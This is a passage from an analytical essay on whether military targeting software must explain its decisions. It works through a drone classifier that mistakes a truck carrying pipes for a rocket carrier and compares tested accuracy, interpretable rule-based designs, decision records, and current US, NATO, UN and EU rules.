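Wood and Rebera say that, other things being equal, a commander should choose not to deploy opaque software. Their main exception rests on the idea that judgment is a limited resource, which tiredness and overload can exhaust. They imagine a commander who can handle the threats she faces now but could not cope if the enemy opened a second front. She might then let an opaque system deal with incoming missiles so that she can think about everything else. She still ought not to deploy it unless she has some understanding of what mistakes it might make and how serious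 they could be.

Explanations may also do harm by making people too confident. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, a 2024 paper on intensive care, reports that health workers may put unwarranted trust in models that emphasise explainability, and seem to become worse at catching the models' major errors. The same could happen in the truck case. A heat map over the long cylinders might reassure the operator, although it would look the same if the cylinders were pipes.

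The comparison with an animal handler is weak because an operator gets less feedback. A handler finds out quickly when the dog is wrong, because the bag it reacted to turns out to be empty, but the operator may never learn what was in a truck that burned. On a road where few trucks are rocket carriers, she might also work for weeks without seeing one. Unlike a dog, the system may also be replaced by a new version of itself. Wood and Rebera themselves observe that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the previous version, and that an operator's feel for the old version may not apply to the new one. Her experience is therefore useful alongside test results, but it is a poor substitute for them.

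### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The strongest case for relying on tests comes from medicine. The philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although nobody is sure why it works. They were right because the treatments helped patients. London thinks the same standard should apply to software that diagnoses disease.

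London also argues that people have died because doctors and researchers acted on plausible explanations. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. They stopped the trial early because more people were developing cancer and dying in this group than in the control group. London thinks a good trial is more reliable than a good theory when knowledge of causes is as incomplete as it is in medicine. He calls it "a lethal prejudice" to always prefer simpler models over more accurate ones.

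London's hardest case is a neural network that predicted which patients with pneumonia would die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it ranked patients with asthma as safer than average because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who could go home would have put those patients in danger. The researchers chose a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London argues instead that the network correctly predicted who would die *under the usual treatment*, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a decision nobody had tested it on. He wants regulators to approve each system for specific tasks, much as they approve a drug for specific conditions.

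That is a fair answer, but it depends on somebody noticing that the tested task differs from the actual one. In this case people noticed because they could see what the readable model had learnt about asthma. A test on patients from the same hospitals, who had received the same intensive care, would have shown excellent results.

*Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that doctors should avoid straightforward uses of opaque software, although it treats London's point about aspirin and lithium as the best objection to its own position. *"Just" accuracy?* accepts much of what London says about the gaps in medical knowledge but argues that when software helps to decide who receives scarce care, a fair procedure requires an explanation. A patient who loses a place in intensive care still has grounds for complaint even if the software gets good results on average.

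The most important objection for weapons is that test results may not hold in new settings. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review, quotes the reply that the effects found in drug trials are often thought to carry over to ordinary practice, while a model can perform much worse in another hospital in the same city. The review attributes this to a shift in the data. Aspirin acts on human bodies, which differ little from one hospital to the next, whereas software may have learnt from a particular scanner or from local record-keeping habits.

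In war, an enemy who learns what targeting software looks for will disguise launchers as lorries, whereas diseases don't change their appearance to deceive a hospital's scanner. Doctors can also stop a treatment that isn't working, but nobody can undo a missile strike. London's argument therefore supports relying on tests for weapons only if the tests are much closer to actual use, and much more frequent, than medical software would need.

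### People misreport their reasons too

Supporters of tested performance also ask why machines should have to meet a standard that people do not. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* points out that an intensive-care doctor's decision to admit a patient often rests partly on intuition or unnoticed bias. Doctors are allowed to practise anyway. Supporters of the parity argument go further and claim that the reasons people do give are often false.

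Much of the evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one experiment, 81 male psychology students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to prompt particular answers in a later task. For example, students who had learnt "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. Yet when asked why they had given their answers, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs, though nearly all of them could remember the pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

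In another study, 52 people in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When interviewers suggested that position had affected the choice, nearly everyone denied it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons often report what would plausibly cause someone to act that way, rather than looking inward. Their answer can be right if the true cause was easy to notice and seemed a likely influence. A soldier who fires because someone has just shot at him will probably report the reason correctly. He is less likely to know that he misjudged a truck because the previous three trucks were launchers.

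Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch people giving false reasons. They showed each of 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked the person to explain the choice. In three of the fifteen cases, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

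The participants noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 cases, or 13%. Counting everyone who later claimed to have noticed something raised the figure to no more than 26%. People missed swaps between very different faces about as often as swaps between similar ones. Those who missed the swap then explained a choice they had not made. Some praised features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the explanations of real choices. The researchers call the effect choice blindness. In later experiments with tastes and smells, people who had chosen between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit missed at least half the swaps.

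*I, Black Box* (Kovite, 2019) retells the most extreme case, an experiment on a patient whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain. Researchers showed a chicken's foot to the left half, which controls speech, and an image connected with snow to the right half. He pointed to a snow shovel with his left hand, which the right half controls. When the researchers asked why, he said he needed a shovel to clean out the chicken shed, although the speaking half of his brain had no access to the real reason.

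This evidence is striking but narrower than the parity argument needs. The split-brain patient had undergone rare surgery. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they also admit that they were no better than their subjects at predicting what would have an effect. Critics objected that the pair never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and also reanalysed one of the related studies and found clear evidence that people did have access to the causes of their judgments. Choosing stockings or a pretty face is also unlike identifying a military target, because it has no correct answer, nobody trains for it, and little depends on the result. The experiments show that a sincere and detailed explanation can be false, but they do not establish how often a trained soldier's explanation is false.

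### Whether this excuses the machine

Kovite, a legal adviser on the law of war, concludes from these experiments that armed forces should want explainable software, because it might be easier to correct than people. One could also conclude that machines need not explain themselves, because people can't either.

Her main example is the 2015 US attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed about 40 civilians. The attackers had mistaken it for a similarly shaped building held by the Taliban. Before they fired, a crew member on the aircraft asked whether the people outside might be civilians. The person directing them from the ground answered that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people in it were hostile. His answer was circular, because it assumed the identification that the question put in doubt. Kovite thinks a machine asked to reassess a target would be unlikely to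 make that mistake. That is optimistic, because an image classifier asked to look again at the same picture will normally return the same label.

Kovite's argument is also weaker in the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of an American nuclear attack was false. Petrov gave good reasons, including that five missiles were too few for a real attack and that ground radar showed nothing. He also mentioned a funny feeling in his gut. Kovite thinks the feeling probably drove his decision more than the reasons did. Nobody can know that, but it matters less than it might seem, because his reasons were good evidence that the warning was false whatever drove his decision.

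The same distinction applies to the soldier who reports a rocket carrier. The experiments cast doubt on his account of *why* he came to believe it, but much less on his report of what is in front of him. If he says he can see a launch rail, the commander can ask someone else to look for it. If the rail is there, the belief is well founded, even if the soldier really made up his mind because of the road. An operator who checks a label against the picture also has reasons that someone else can check. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, similarly argues that being able to explain the decision is what matters in the end, and that this is possible with an opaque system as long as people give it the right role.

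So the parity argument defeats the claim that machines must be barred because, unlike soldiers, they cannot report the true causes of their outputs. It doesn't show that either should be believed without checks. Courts already treat people's accounts of themselves with suspicion, and compare them with physical evidence and what other witnesses saw. Those checks can fail too. *This is the person you selected* (2014) describes a criminal case in which a miscommunication over an eyewitness's identification went unnoticed until the appeal two years later, when the defendant's solicitor discovered it by watching the tapes of the identification.

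Investigators can cross-examine a soldier, confront him with contradictions and ask what he would have done if the truck had been white. A court can punish him, and the prospect of punishment gives him a reason to be careful. None of this works on a classifier. Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?* notes that armed forces accept that machines are not responsible under the laws of war, so someone among the people who built, chose or used the system has to answer for what happens.

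But investigators can rerun a stored model. Nisbett and Wilson had to compare many people to show that position influenced the choice of stockings, because they couldn't have one shopper make the same choice afresh with the stockings in a different order. With the truck, engineers can almost do this. They can paint the cylinders out of the image, replace the road or remove the dust, and run the same software each time. If the score falls to 0.15 without the cylinders but stays at 0.90 with a different road, they have learnt that the cylinders strongly affected this score and the change of road did not. This would explain the score more firmly than an interview could explain a soldier's decision, but it would not justify the strike.

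### Whether accuracy has to suffer

The case for putting performance first is strongest if making a model explainable also makes it less accurate. The Asser Institute explains the usual argument that developers make a model understandable by simplifying it, which reduces its predictive power. In a weapon, that means more mistakes. Suppose an opaque detector wrongly flags 2% of ordinary trucks and an inherently interpretable one wrongly flags 5%. Among 9,900 ordinary trucks, the opaque detector wrongly flags 198 and the interpretable one 495. Anyone who insists on the interpretable detector has to justify putting 297 more trucks at risk.

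Kwik and Van Engers (2023), in *Performance or Explainability?*, conclude that the law of war sets a minimum for both performance and explainability, and that once a weapon has reached both, performance should take priority. If both detectors were explainable enough, the state should choose the one with fewer errors. If the opaque detector fell below the minimum for explainability, the state could not choose it merely because it was more accurate. Someone who cared only about the number of deaths would reject this restriction. Kwik and Van Engers keep it because of the duties of review and investigation that they set out in their earlier work.

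The rule is less precise than it sounds. Armies can count errors, but they have no unit for measuring explainability, so it is hard to tell whether a heat map or a list of inputs meets the minimum. The amount of accuracy at stake also matters, since giving up a tenth of a percentage point for a model that engineers can correct may save lives over several years of use.

Some researchers deny that making a model interpretable usually makes it less accurate. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that where the data consist of meaningful variables, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, simple models often predict about as well as opaque ones. Images are a harder case because a single pixel means very little. Other researchers think the trade-off exists in some settings but not in others, depending on the field, the risks and how much time and money the developers have. These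 findings and arguments suggest that nobody should assume in advance how much accuracy an interpretable model would lose. A developer who says that an interpretable detector would be less accurate should build one, test it and the opaque detector on the same trucks, and report the difference.

### What a test result proves

Putting performance first requires people to read test results correctly, which is harder than it looks. Suppose a detector flags trucks as rocket carriers. In tests, it flags 95% of carriers and wrongly flags 5% of other trucks. The army then uses it on a road where 1 truck in 100 is a carrier.

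Of 10,000 trucks on that road, 100 are rocket carriers. The detector flags 95 of them, along with 5% of the other 9,900 trucks, which is 495. So about 16% of the 590 flagged trucks are carriers. An army that attacked every flagged truck would destroy about five other trucks for each rocket carrier.

In general, if *p* is the share of trucks that are carriers, *s* the share of carriers that the detector flags and *f* the share of other trucks that it flags, then the share of flagged trucks that are carriers is

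*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

As with the score of 0.90, the result changes greatly with the mix of trucks, even though the detector stays the same:

| Share of trucks that are carriers | Share of flagged trucks that are carriers |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 20 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% |

Test sets often contain a far higher share of the rare objects than real roads do, because engineers need enough examples to measure, so a manufacturer might truthfully report the 95% in the last row. Overall accuracy is no better a guide. This detector classifies 95% of all trucks correctly in every row of the table, but on the road with 1 carrier in 100 trucks, a detector that never flagged anything would classify 99% correctly.

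Just Security's article argues that an army that is right 99.9% of the time has still not done enough if it can't say how it applies the law in the remaining cases. Also, even if the detector caught 99.9% of carriers and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of other trucks, about one in eleven of the trucks it flagged on this road would not be a carrier.

The rate of false alarms can change too, because the 5% figure for other trucks is an average over the trucks in the test. Suppose that 5% of those trucks carried pipes, and that the detector wrongly flagged 62% of the pipe trucks but only 2% of the rest. The average is then exactly 5%. Near a pipe depot, where half the ordinary trucks carry pipes, the same detector would wrongly flag 32% of ordinary trucks. With 1 carrier in 100 trucks, only about 3% of flagged trucks would be carriers. The software would be the same, and the manufacturer's figures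 would still be correct for the test they came from.

The number of tests also matters. If a detector catches all 100 launchers in a test, its true miss rate could still be almost 3%, because a detector with that rate would have about a one-in-twenty chance of catching all 100. To rule out a miss rate above 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence, testers would need about 3,000 launchers and no misses. Few armies have photographs of 3,000 different enemy launchers, and 3,000 photographs of the same ten would be much weaker evidence.

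A test result should therefore come with conditions of use. For the detector, these would include the camera, the weather, the types of truck, the other traffic on the road and a realistic range for the share of carriers. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in the desert. Just Security describes a less obvious problem. Software might treat people digging beside a road at night as insurgents planting bombs, but in some countries road crews work at night because it is cooler. Wood and Rebera recommend limits on where and for how long a system may operate when its user is unsure how it will behave.

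Commanders will seldom know exactly what share of trucks are carriers. If intelligence officers can only place it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20, then between 2% and 50% of flagged trucks are carriers, and the commander needs other evidence before an attack. The officers can narrow the 2% to 50% range by checking a random sample of flagged trucks with a second drone, which does not require them to understand the network.

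Choosing the right conditions is harder, because roads differ in too many ways to test them all, and testers have to guess which differences will affect the detector. If engineers have found that it reacts to long cylinders, they will test it on pipes, logs and drainage tubes, and warn commanders about the depot. Otherwise they may test it in rain, snow and fog but never on a pipe. Some explanation of the detector's behaviour therefore helps the people who design the tests, even if the operator never sees it.

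## The case for reasons built in and recorded beforehand

The third view holds that designers should decide what a detector may react to before anyone uses it, rather than leave engineers to discover by experiment that it reacts to long cylinders. Its supporters distrust the score because it gives a commander no grounds to check. They also distrust an account written after the strike by people who know that the truck carried pipes and may lose their jobs over it. They would accept a lethal decision only if the system followed rules that people had stated in advance or left a record from which someone else could reconstruct the decision. Rules explain how the system got from the facts to the decision, while a record preserves what it treated as the facts.

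In *Explaining in Time*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021) argue that robots that share spaces with people should have their reasons built in and recorded beforehand. They object that post-hoc interpretations only approximate what happened inside a system and may miss the real cause. They also discuss a stricter position from Robbins (2019), who argues that if a decision would be unacceptable without a direct explanation, nobody should hand it to an opaque model, because such models are meant to find patterns that nobody specified. Chess decisions don't need that kind of explanation, since the program AlphaZero can win without explaining its moves and without hurting anyone.

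### A points table for trucks

The simplest design is an inherently interpretable model, which Rudin recommends in place of opaque ones. For the truck it might be a table of five features, with a rule that the software flags any vehicle scoring 6 or more:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Launch rail | 4 |
| Stabilising legs | 3 |
| Four or more axles | 2 |
| Long cylinders on the bed | 1 |
| Known pipe depot nearby | −3 |

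A program can choose the points by searching for the small whole numbers that best separate carriers from other trucks in labelled examples, with a penalty for each extra feature to keep the table short. The truck with the pipes has four axles and long cylinders, and there is a depot nearby, so it scores 0. If the commander asks why the software didn't flag the truck, the answer is that it had no rail and no legs. A decision tree would reach a similar result through a series of questions, perhaps starting with the rail, and the path through them would be the explanation.

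Testers can also check such a model completely, because five yes-or-no features allow only 32 combinations, which an engineer could go through in an afternoon. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) describes how the aviation software standard DO-178C already requires tests of the conditions that contribute to a decision. That standard was written for code in which a programmer had set down each rule. Most such standards don't fit software that learns its rules from data, and in 2021 Tambon and colleagues knew of no method for certifying such software.

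But a model that people can read may still be wrong. Suppose each point doubles the odds that a truck is a carrier, and that 6 points meant odds of 9 to 1 in tests where half the trucks were carriers. On the road where one truck in a hundred is a carrier, 6 points means odds of 9 to 99, or about 8%. Even a truck with the rail, the legs, the axles and the cylinders, and no depot nearby, would score only 10, which means odds of 144 to 99, or about 59%. People can easily work this out from the table, but they would still need more evidence to be surer that the truck is a carrier.

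The larger weakness is that the table depends on a separate step to detect the rail, and with images a neural network usually does this. Through dust, a rack for holding pipes might look like a launch rail. The truck would then score 4, and only the depot would keep it below the threshold. If nobody had entered the depot in the database, the truck would score 7. The software would flag it and list the reasons as a launch rail, four axles and long cylinders. Those reasons would faithfully explain the flag, but the table would not help with the one step that failed, which was identifying the rack. An enemy who obtained the table could also exploit it by hiding a real launcher's rail and legs under a tarpaulin.

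### Norms that the machine can cite

In the late 2000s the American roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an "ethical governor" for armed robots. It checked each attack the robot's software proposed before the weapon could carry it out. The governor allowed an attack only if it broke none of the prohibitions that programmers had taken from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and if at least one rule required it. When the governor blocked an attack, an engineer could find out which prohibition was responsible.

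Arnold and colleagues go further and have the machine plan with its norms, so that it can answer questions from them. Their example is a robot that shops for its owner. It has two rules, which they write in a logic with symbols for time. *G* means "now and at every later step" and *F* means "now or at some later step". For every object *x* in the shop:

*G* ¬(holding(*x*) ∧ ¬bought(*x*) ∧ left-store)

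*F* (holding(*x*) ∧ left-store)

The higher-priority rule forbids shoplifting, so the robot must never be outside the shop with something it hasn't bought. The lower-priority rule requires it to leave with every object. No number of breaches of a lower-priority rule can outweigh one breach of a higher-priority rule. Rules with equal priority have weights, which set how many breaches of one are as bad as a breach of the other. The shop sells a watch and a pair of glasses, and the robot can afford only one. The planning program compares the breaches each plan would involve and picks the best plan. The robot buys the glasses and leaves without the watch.

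A person can then ask why the robot did not leave with everything. The program first checks that the question is based on fact. Someone who asked why the robot had bought nothing would be told that it had bought the glasses. The program then checks whether the robot could have done what the question suggests. It could not have bought both objects, for example. If there was a real alternative, the program finds the best one and compares the rules it would break with those broken by the robot's actual plan. Here the best alternative was to pay for the watch and walk out with the glasses as well, and the robot answers that this would have broken a more important rule. The explanation is faithful because the planner used the same comparison to choose what to do.

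In the truck case, the higher-priority rule might forbid an attack on any vehicle that only one source has identified, and the lower one might require the system to stop rocket carriers from reaching the town. If the drone's label were the only identification, the system would hold fire and could report which rule had stopped it. Explicit plans would also help investigators. Arnold and colleagues point out that a robot may drop an object because its gripper slipped or because it wrongly registered an instruction to let go, and that nobody can tell which without knowing what the robot was trying to do. Likewise, if a missile hit a lorry, investigators would need to know whether the system had aimed at the lorry or had aimed at a launcher and missed.

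The method assumes that the robot sees the true state of the world and knows exactly what its actions will lead to. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open how a robot should explain a decision based on probabilities, or admit what it doesn't know. The assumption does no harm in a toy shop, but on the road it could get people killed. If a second sensor made the same mistake about the pipes, the system would attack and explain that waiting would have let a rocket carrier reach the town. That explanation would match the system's reasoning but would be false, because there was no rocket carrier.

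Rules also cover only situations that somebody anticipated. Arnold and colleagues describe a delivery robot in Pittsburgh that waited on the ramp between the pavement and the road for a crossing light, trapping a student in a wheelchair on the street. The robot could not recognise that it was blocking someone's way, and its makers later promised to change its map.

Strict priorities also fit the law of war badly. If sparing civilians always comes first, the system can never make an attack that would harm even one, although the law allows harm that isn't excessive. If sparing civilians and stopping rockets have equal priority, somebody has to choose weights that set how many launchers a civilian's life is worth. Commanders now make such judgments without putting a number on them. Writing the number down would have the advantage of letting others challenge it, but the number could still be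 wrong.

### A network that sees and rules that decide

Some designers want to combine neural networks, which are better at recognising things, with rules, which are easier to check. In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers propose such a targeting system. The part that perceives and predicts may use neural networks. It takes in intelligence about the situation, lists possible attacks, predicts the possible results of each and how likely they are, and rates those results for military advantage and harm to civilians. It would learn to rate them by training on examples that people had scored.

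Explicit tests then remove options. They drop any attack that a treaty forbids or that would not achieve the commander's goals. They apply the rule that an attacker who can gain a similar advantage from several targets must choose the one that endangers civilians least. They also compare expected harm, *IH*, with expected military advantage, *MA*. An attack is proportionate if

*IH* / *MA* ≤ *p*,

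where *p* is a limit that somebody has to set. To minimise harm, the system looks for the attack with the lowest ratio. It ranks whatever survives by military advantage.

Suppose the operator could hit the truck now, beside some houses, with an expected harm of 4, or half a minute later on open road, with an expected harm of 2. Destroying a rocket carrier would bring an advantage of 10, and *p* is 0.5. (All of these numbers are invented.) If the system takes the score of 0.90 as the probability that the truck is a carrier, the expected advantage is 9. The ratios of harm to advantage are 0.44 and 0.22, both below *p*, so both attacks are proportionate and the system selects the open road. But on a road where one truck in a hundred is a carrier, the probability is about one in twelve and the expected advantage is 0.83. The ratios are then 4.8 and 2.4, and both attacks are illegal, even without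 counting harm to the driver, who is probably a civilian if his truck carries pipes. The same legal test is applied correctly in both cases, but its result depends on the probability taken from the network's output.

The proposed design makes the legal reasoning visible, but none of its tests separately checks whether the truck is a military objective. The system makes that judgment earlier, in the part that nobody can read, and rates military advantage there too. Kwik and colleagues defend this by arguing that the law sets no rigid standard for such assessments and that commanders already make them subjectively. Yet these judgments are much of what is difficult in the legal reasoning, and they are the ones that Sullivan, writing for the Lieber Institute, was most reluctant to leave to an opaque model.

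The visible part is still useful because people can dispute it. A lawyer who reads the rule for minimising harm will notice that it ranks an attack with a harm of 4 and an advantage of 10 above one with a harm of 3 and an advantage of 6. She might say that the duty to spare civilians requires the second attack. Nobody could dispute the ranking this way if a network had learned it from examples.

Kwik and colleagues have not built the system, and they expect some parts, such as telling fighters from civilians, to remain very difficult. They would verify the rules by formal and legal analysis, but the perceiving part only by statistics on its accuracy, which brings back all the difficulties of interpreting a test result. The third view depends on the second in this respect, because reasons built into the software are only as reliable as the tests of the part that supplies the facts.

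### Instructions fixed in advance

If nobody supervises the weapon after launch, people have to give it their reasons beforehand. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, adapts the advance care directive, in which patients state the treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. A commander would sign an "advance control directive" for a system that acts too fast for people to follow, acts so slowly that their attention would wander, or belongs to a swarm too large to supervise. Before signing, the commander would rehearse with the system in simulation, slowing down the fast decisions and speeding up the dull stretches, and would consult lawyers and engineers.

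Devitt suggests that a directive might describe the system and its weak points, the terrain and weather it can cope with, the missions it may carry out and the law that governs them. It would set out the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for which function, the safety procedures, and what to do with a damaged machine. It would also provide for records of the system's internal processes and surroundings, so that people could review what it did. After a death, investigators could compare the strike with the directive to see whether the machine had exceeded its instructions or the commander had authorised too much.

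A patient's directive carries less weight if her doctors told her too little, and Devitt applies the same reasoning to commanders. A commander who never learnt that the tests included few lorries carrying pipes has not meaningfully accepted the risk of hitting one.

The main objection also comes from medicine. Devitt reports extensive evidence that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness changes quickly and nobody can discuss every turn it might take. War is no more predictable than illness. She replies that machines, unlike patients, can't change their minds, and that people can restrict what machines do, so a directive might still work for a limited set of functions.

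That seems more true of some restrictions than others. A directive that says "attack only rocket carriers" leaves the hardest question, whether the truck is a rocket carrier, to the classifier. Another directive might confine the weapon to a particular stretch of road for twenty minutes, allow a single strike and rule out any attack within five kilometres of the depot. The machine can follow those limits without knowing what is on the truck. The depot limit would have saved the driver, but only if somebody had thought to include it.

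### A decision record for the truck

An investigator needs to know what information the system treated as true and how people responded, whatever the system's design. A full decision record for the strike on the truck might read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Times | Label appeared 14:02:10; operator approved 14:02:58; impact 14:03:06 |
| Inputs | Original frames from 14:01:30 onwards, half of them blurred by dust; camera settings; positions of drone and truck |
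| Software | Version of the classifier, with a preserved copy; alert threshold 0.80 |
| Outputs | "Rocket carrier" 0.90, "flatbed lorry" 0.07; scores on earlier frames between 0.61 and 0.93 |
| Available but not shown | Report of a pipe depot three kilometres away, in the database since that morning |
| Screen | Exactly what the operator saw, second by second |
| Operator's actions | Enlarged the image for 4 seconds; opened the request for a second drone at 14:02:31 and closed it at 14:02:36 |
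| Alternatives rejected | By the software: "flatbed lorry". By the operator: a second drone, four minutes away |
| Authority | Who had authorised the mission and under what rules; clearance for one shot, valid until 14:03:10 |
| Findings afterwards | Steel pipes in the wreck; who reported them and when |

The row for rejected alternatives separates the options the software ranked lower from those the operator turned down, because different people are responsible for them. Warning the town and stopping the truck at a checkpoint are both missing from the row. Nobody seems to have considered them, though the record can only prove that nobody entered them.

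The record doesn't need a row for the network's internal calculations, because investigators can rerun the original frames through the preserved copy. If the result isn't the recorded 0.90, either the record is incomplete or someone has tampered with it.

### What a court could infer

A court could conclude from this record that the operator had 48 seconds between the label and her approval, that she had an enlarged picture in front of her for four of those seconds, and that she thought about a second drone. It could also see that the depot report never reached her screen. Because the scores were unsteady, the court would have reason to ask why the screen showed only the latest one.

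The court could conclude only that the picture was on her screen for four seconds, not that she looked at it for that long. An eye tracker could help show how long she looked, but not what she understood. The record also wouldn't establish that she would have rejected the strike if she had known about the depot. A longer time on the screen isn't necessarily better evidence of care, since operators who know their time is being counted may learn to leave the picture open while they do something else.

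The system could make her choose a reason from a menu before approving. She would record it before anyone knew about the pipes, so hindsight couldn't shape it. But it would still be her own report of her reasons, with the weaknesses that the choice blindness experiments exposed. If she had chosen "launcher visible" for all of her last 300 approvals, the entry would be weak evidence of why she approved this one.

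The record also would not show why the classifier labelled something a "rocket carrier" rather than a "flatbed lorry", whereas with the points table it could list the points.

A court has to know that nobody has altered the record since it was made. Engineers can compute a short code, called a hash, from each entry together with the previous entry's code. Changing one entry then changes its code and every later one, so an outside body that holds the latest code can detect the change. An entry that was false when it was written would still pass this check.

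### Storage and secrecy

Uncompressed high-definition video at 30 frames a second takes up about 187 megabytes per second, so a 20-hour flight would produce more than 13 terabytes. Ordinary compression could reduce that to around 45 gigabytes, but it changes the pixels, and a classifier might give the compressed picture a different score. An army could compromise by keeping the original frames only for the two minutes around each alert, or about 22 gigabytes per alert. Investigators could then study the trucks that the software flagged but not the launchers it missed, because a missed launcher sets off no alert.

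Some weapons also destroy their own records. Devitt expects a system to hand over its log when it regains contact with its commander, but a loitering munition cannot do this after it explodes. It would have to transmit its images before impact, and an enemy could prevent that by jamming radio signals.

A complete record would tell an enemy how well the drone sees through dust and what its software looks for, so states have good reason to keep it secret, but they may also want to hide mistakes. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a military aircraft crash asked for the accident report. The US Supreme Court let the government withhold it because the aircraft had been testing secret equipment. When the report became public decades later, the families found that it described poor maintenance and argued that it contained no secrets, but the courts refused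 to reopen the case. The truck driver's family could be refused the record on the same grounds. A judge or an independent inspector with security clearance could read it in private, and the family would then have to trust that person's summary. That is worse than seeing the record but much better than relying on the army's account.

### What the rules require now

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense revised in 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Interfaces must make sense to trained operators and show them the system's status. "Relevant personnel" must also be able to understand, audit and explain the technologies and data sources, to a degree that suits the possible consequences of an unintended attack. An army could meet these requirements without storing the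 48 seconds before each strike or explaining the strike to the driver's family, who are not relevant personnel.

US policy is moving towards less human involvement. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine without publishing it. Bloomberg journalists read it, and their report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, says it describes future systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. A Pentagon official told them that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. According to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, the doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI outputs without human control. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA* adds that a presidential memorandum in early June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, so the policy's 2023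 wording may not last.

A separate Pentagon instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, shows that detailed record-keeping is possible. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that teams using AI to write or test software must keep a list of the models, versions and important datasets involved. This would help an investigator trace how the targeting software was developed, but the requirement doesn't cover the software's individual decisions.

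Explainability and traceability is one of the six principles in NATO's 2021 strategy on artificial intelligence. Members agreed that AI applications should be "appropriately understandable and transparent", and that NATO or national bodies should have ways of checking them. The principle doesn't specify what to record, how long to keep it or who may see it.

The UN conference on certain conventional weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a decision to negotiate binding rules, so the talks do not yet oblige anyone to explain a strike or keep a record of one. Government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on its legal status, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they have two more years to develop it and recommend whether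 it should become a binding protocol. The ICRC regretted the outcome and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations the month before. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* explains that the conference decides by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement, and that activists blamed Russia and the United States.

Rules for civilian software are more precise. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires the makers of high-risk systems to build in automatic logging (Article 12), and both makers and users must keep the logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26). Six months may be too short for a family that sues years after a death. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias and override it. Article 86 entitles people seriously affected by a decision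 to a clear explanation of its main elements and of the part that certain high-risk systems played in it. This right covers software that decides which emergency patients to treat first, but not most diagnostic software, which is high-risk under a different part of the act. Self-driving cars mostly come under vehicle safety law instead.

An amending law has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses the act itself lists, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for software in products that already had safety rules, such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk classification, so it can have little effect before then. The act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It will therefore require a hospital in Europe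 to keep a log of its triage software, but not an army that uses a similar classifier to monitor a road.

### Where the three views depend on facts

Part of the disagreement is about what the dead man's family deserve, which no experiment will settle, but much of the rest depends on facts. If explanations computed after a decision usually identify what produced it, armies could keep their opaque detectors and would have less need for points tables and written norms. Some newer software can also describe its reasons in ordinary language, which would make it much easier to question, provided the description matches what the software did.

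How operators behave also matters. If they approve nearly every label regardless of what the screen shows, neither a list of reasons nor a log of their four seconds will save the driver, and the detector's error rate matters most. If a good explanation leads them to reject wrong labels without also rejecting right ones, the case for making reasons a condition of use is stronger. The value of the decision record depends on whether investigators of real deaths have been able to find the cause from the data they had, and on what was missing when they could not.

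## Whether explanations computed afterwards report the real cause

An army that keeps an opaque detector has to find out after the strike what produced the score of 0.90. Apart from explanations written by language models, engineers mostly use saliency maps, LIME, Shapley values and counterfactuals for this. Each method correctly describes something about the network, but often not what the commander or the court asked about.

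### How the methods work

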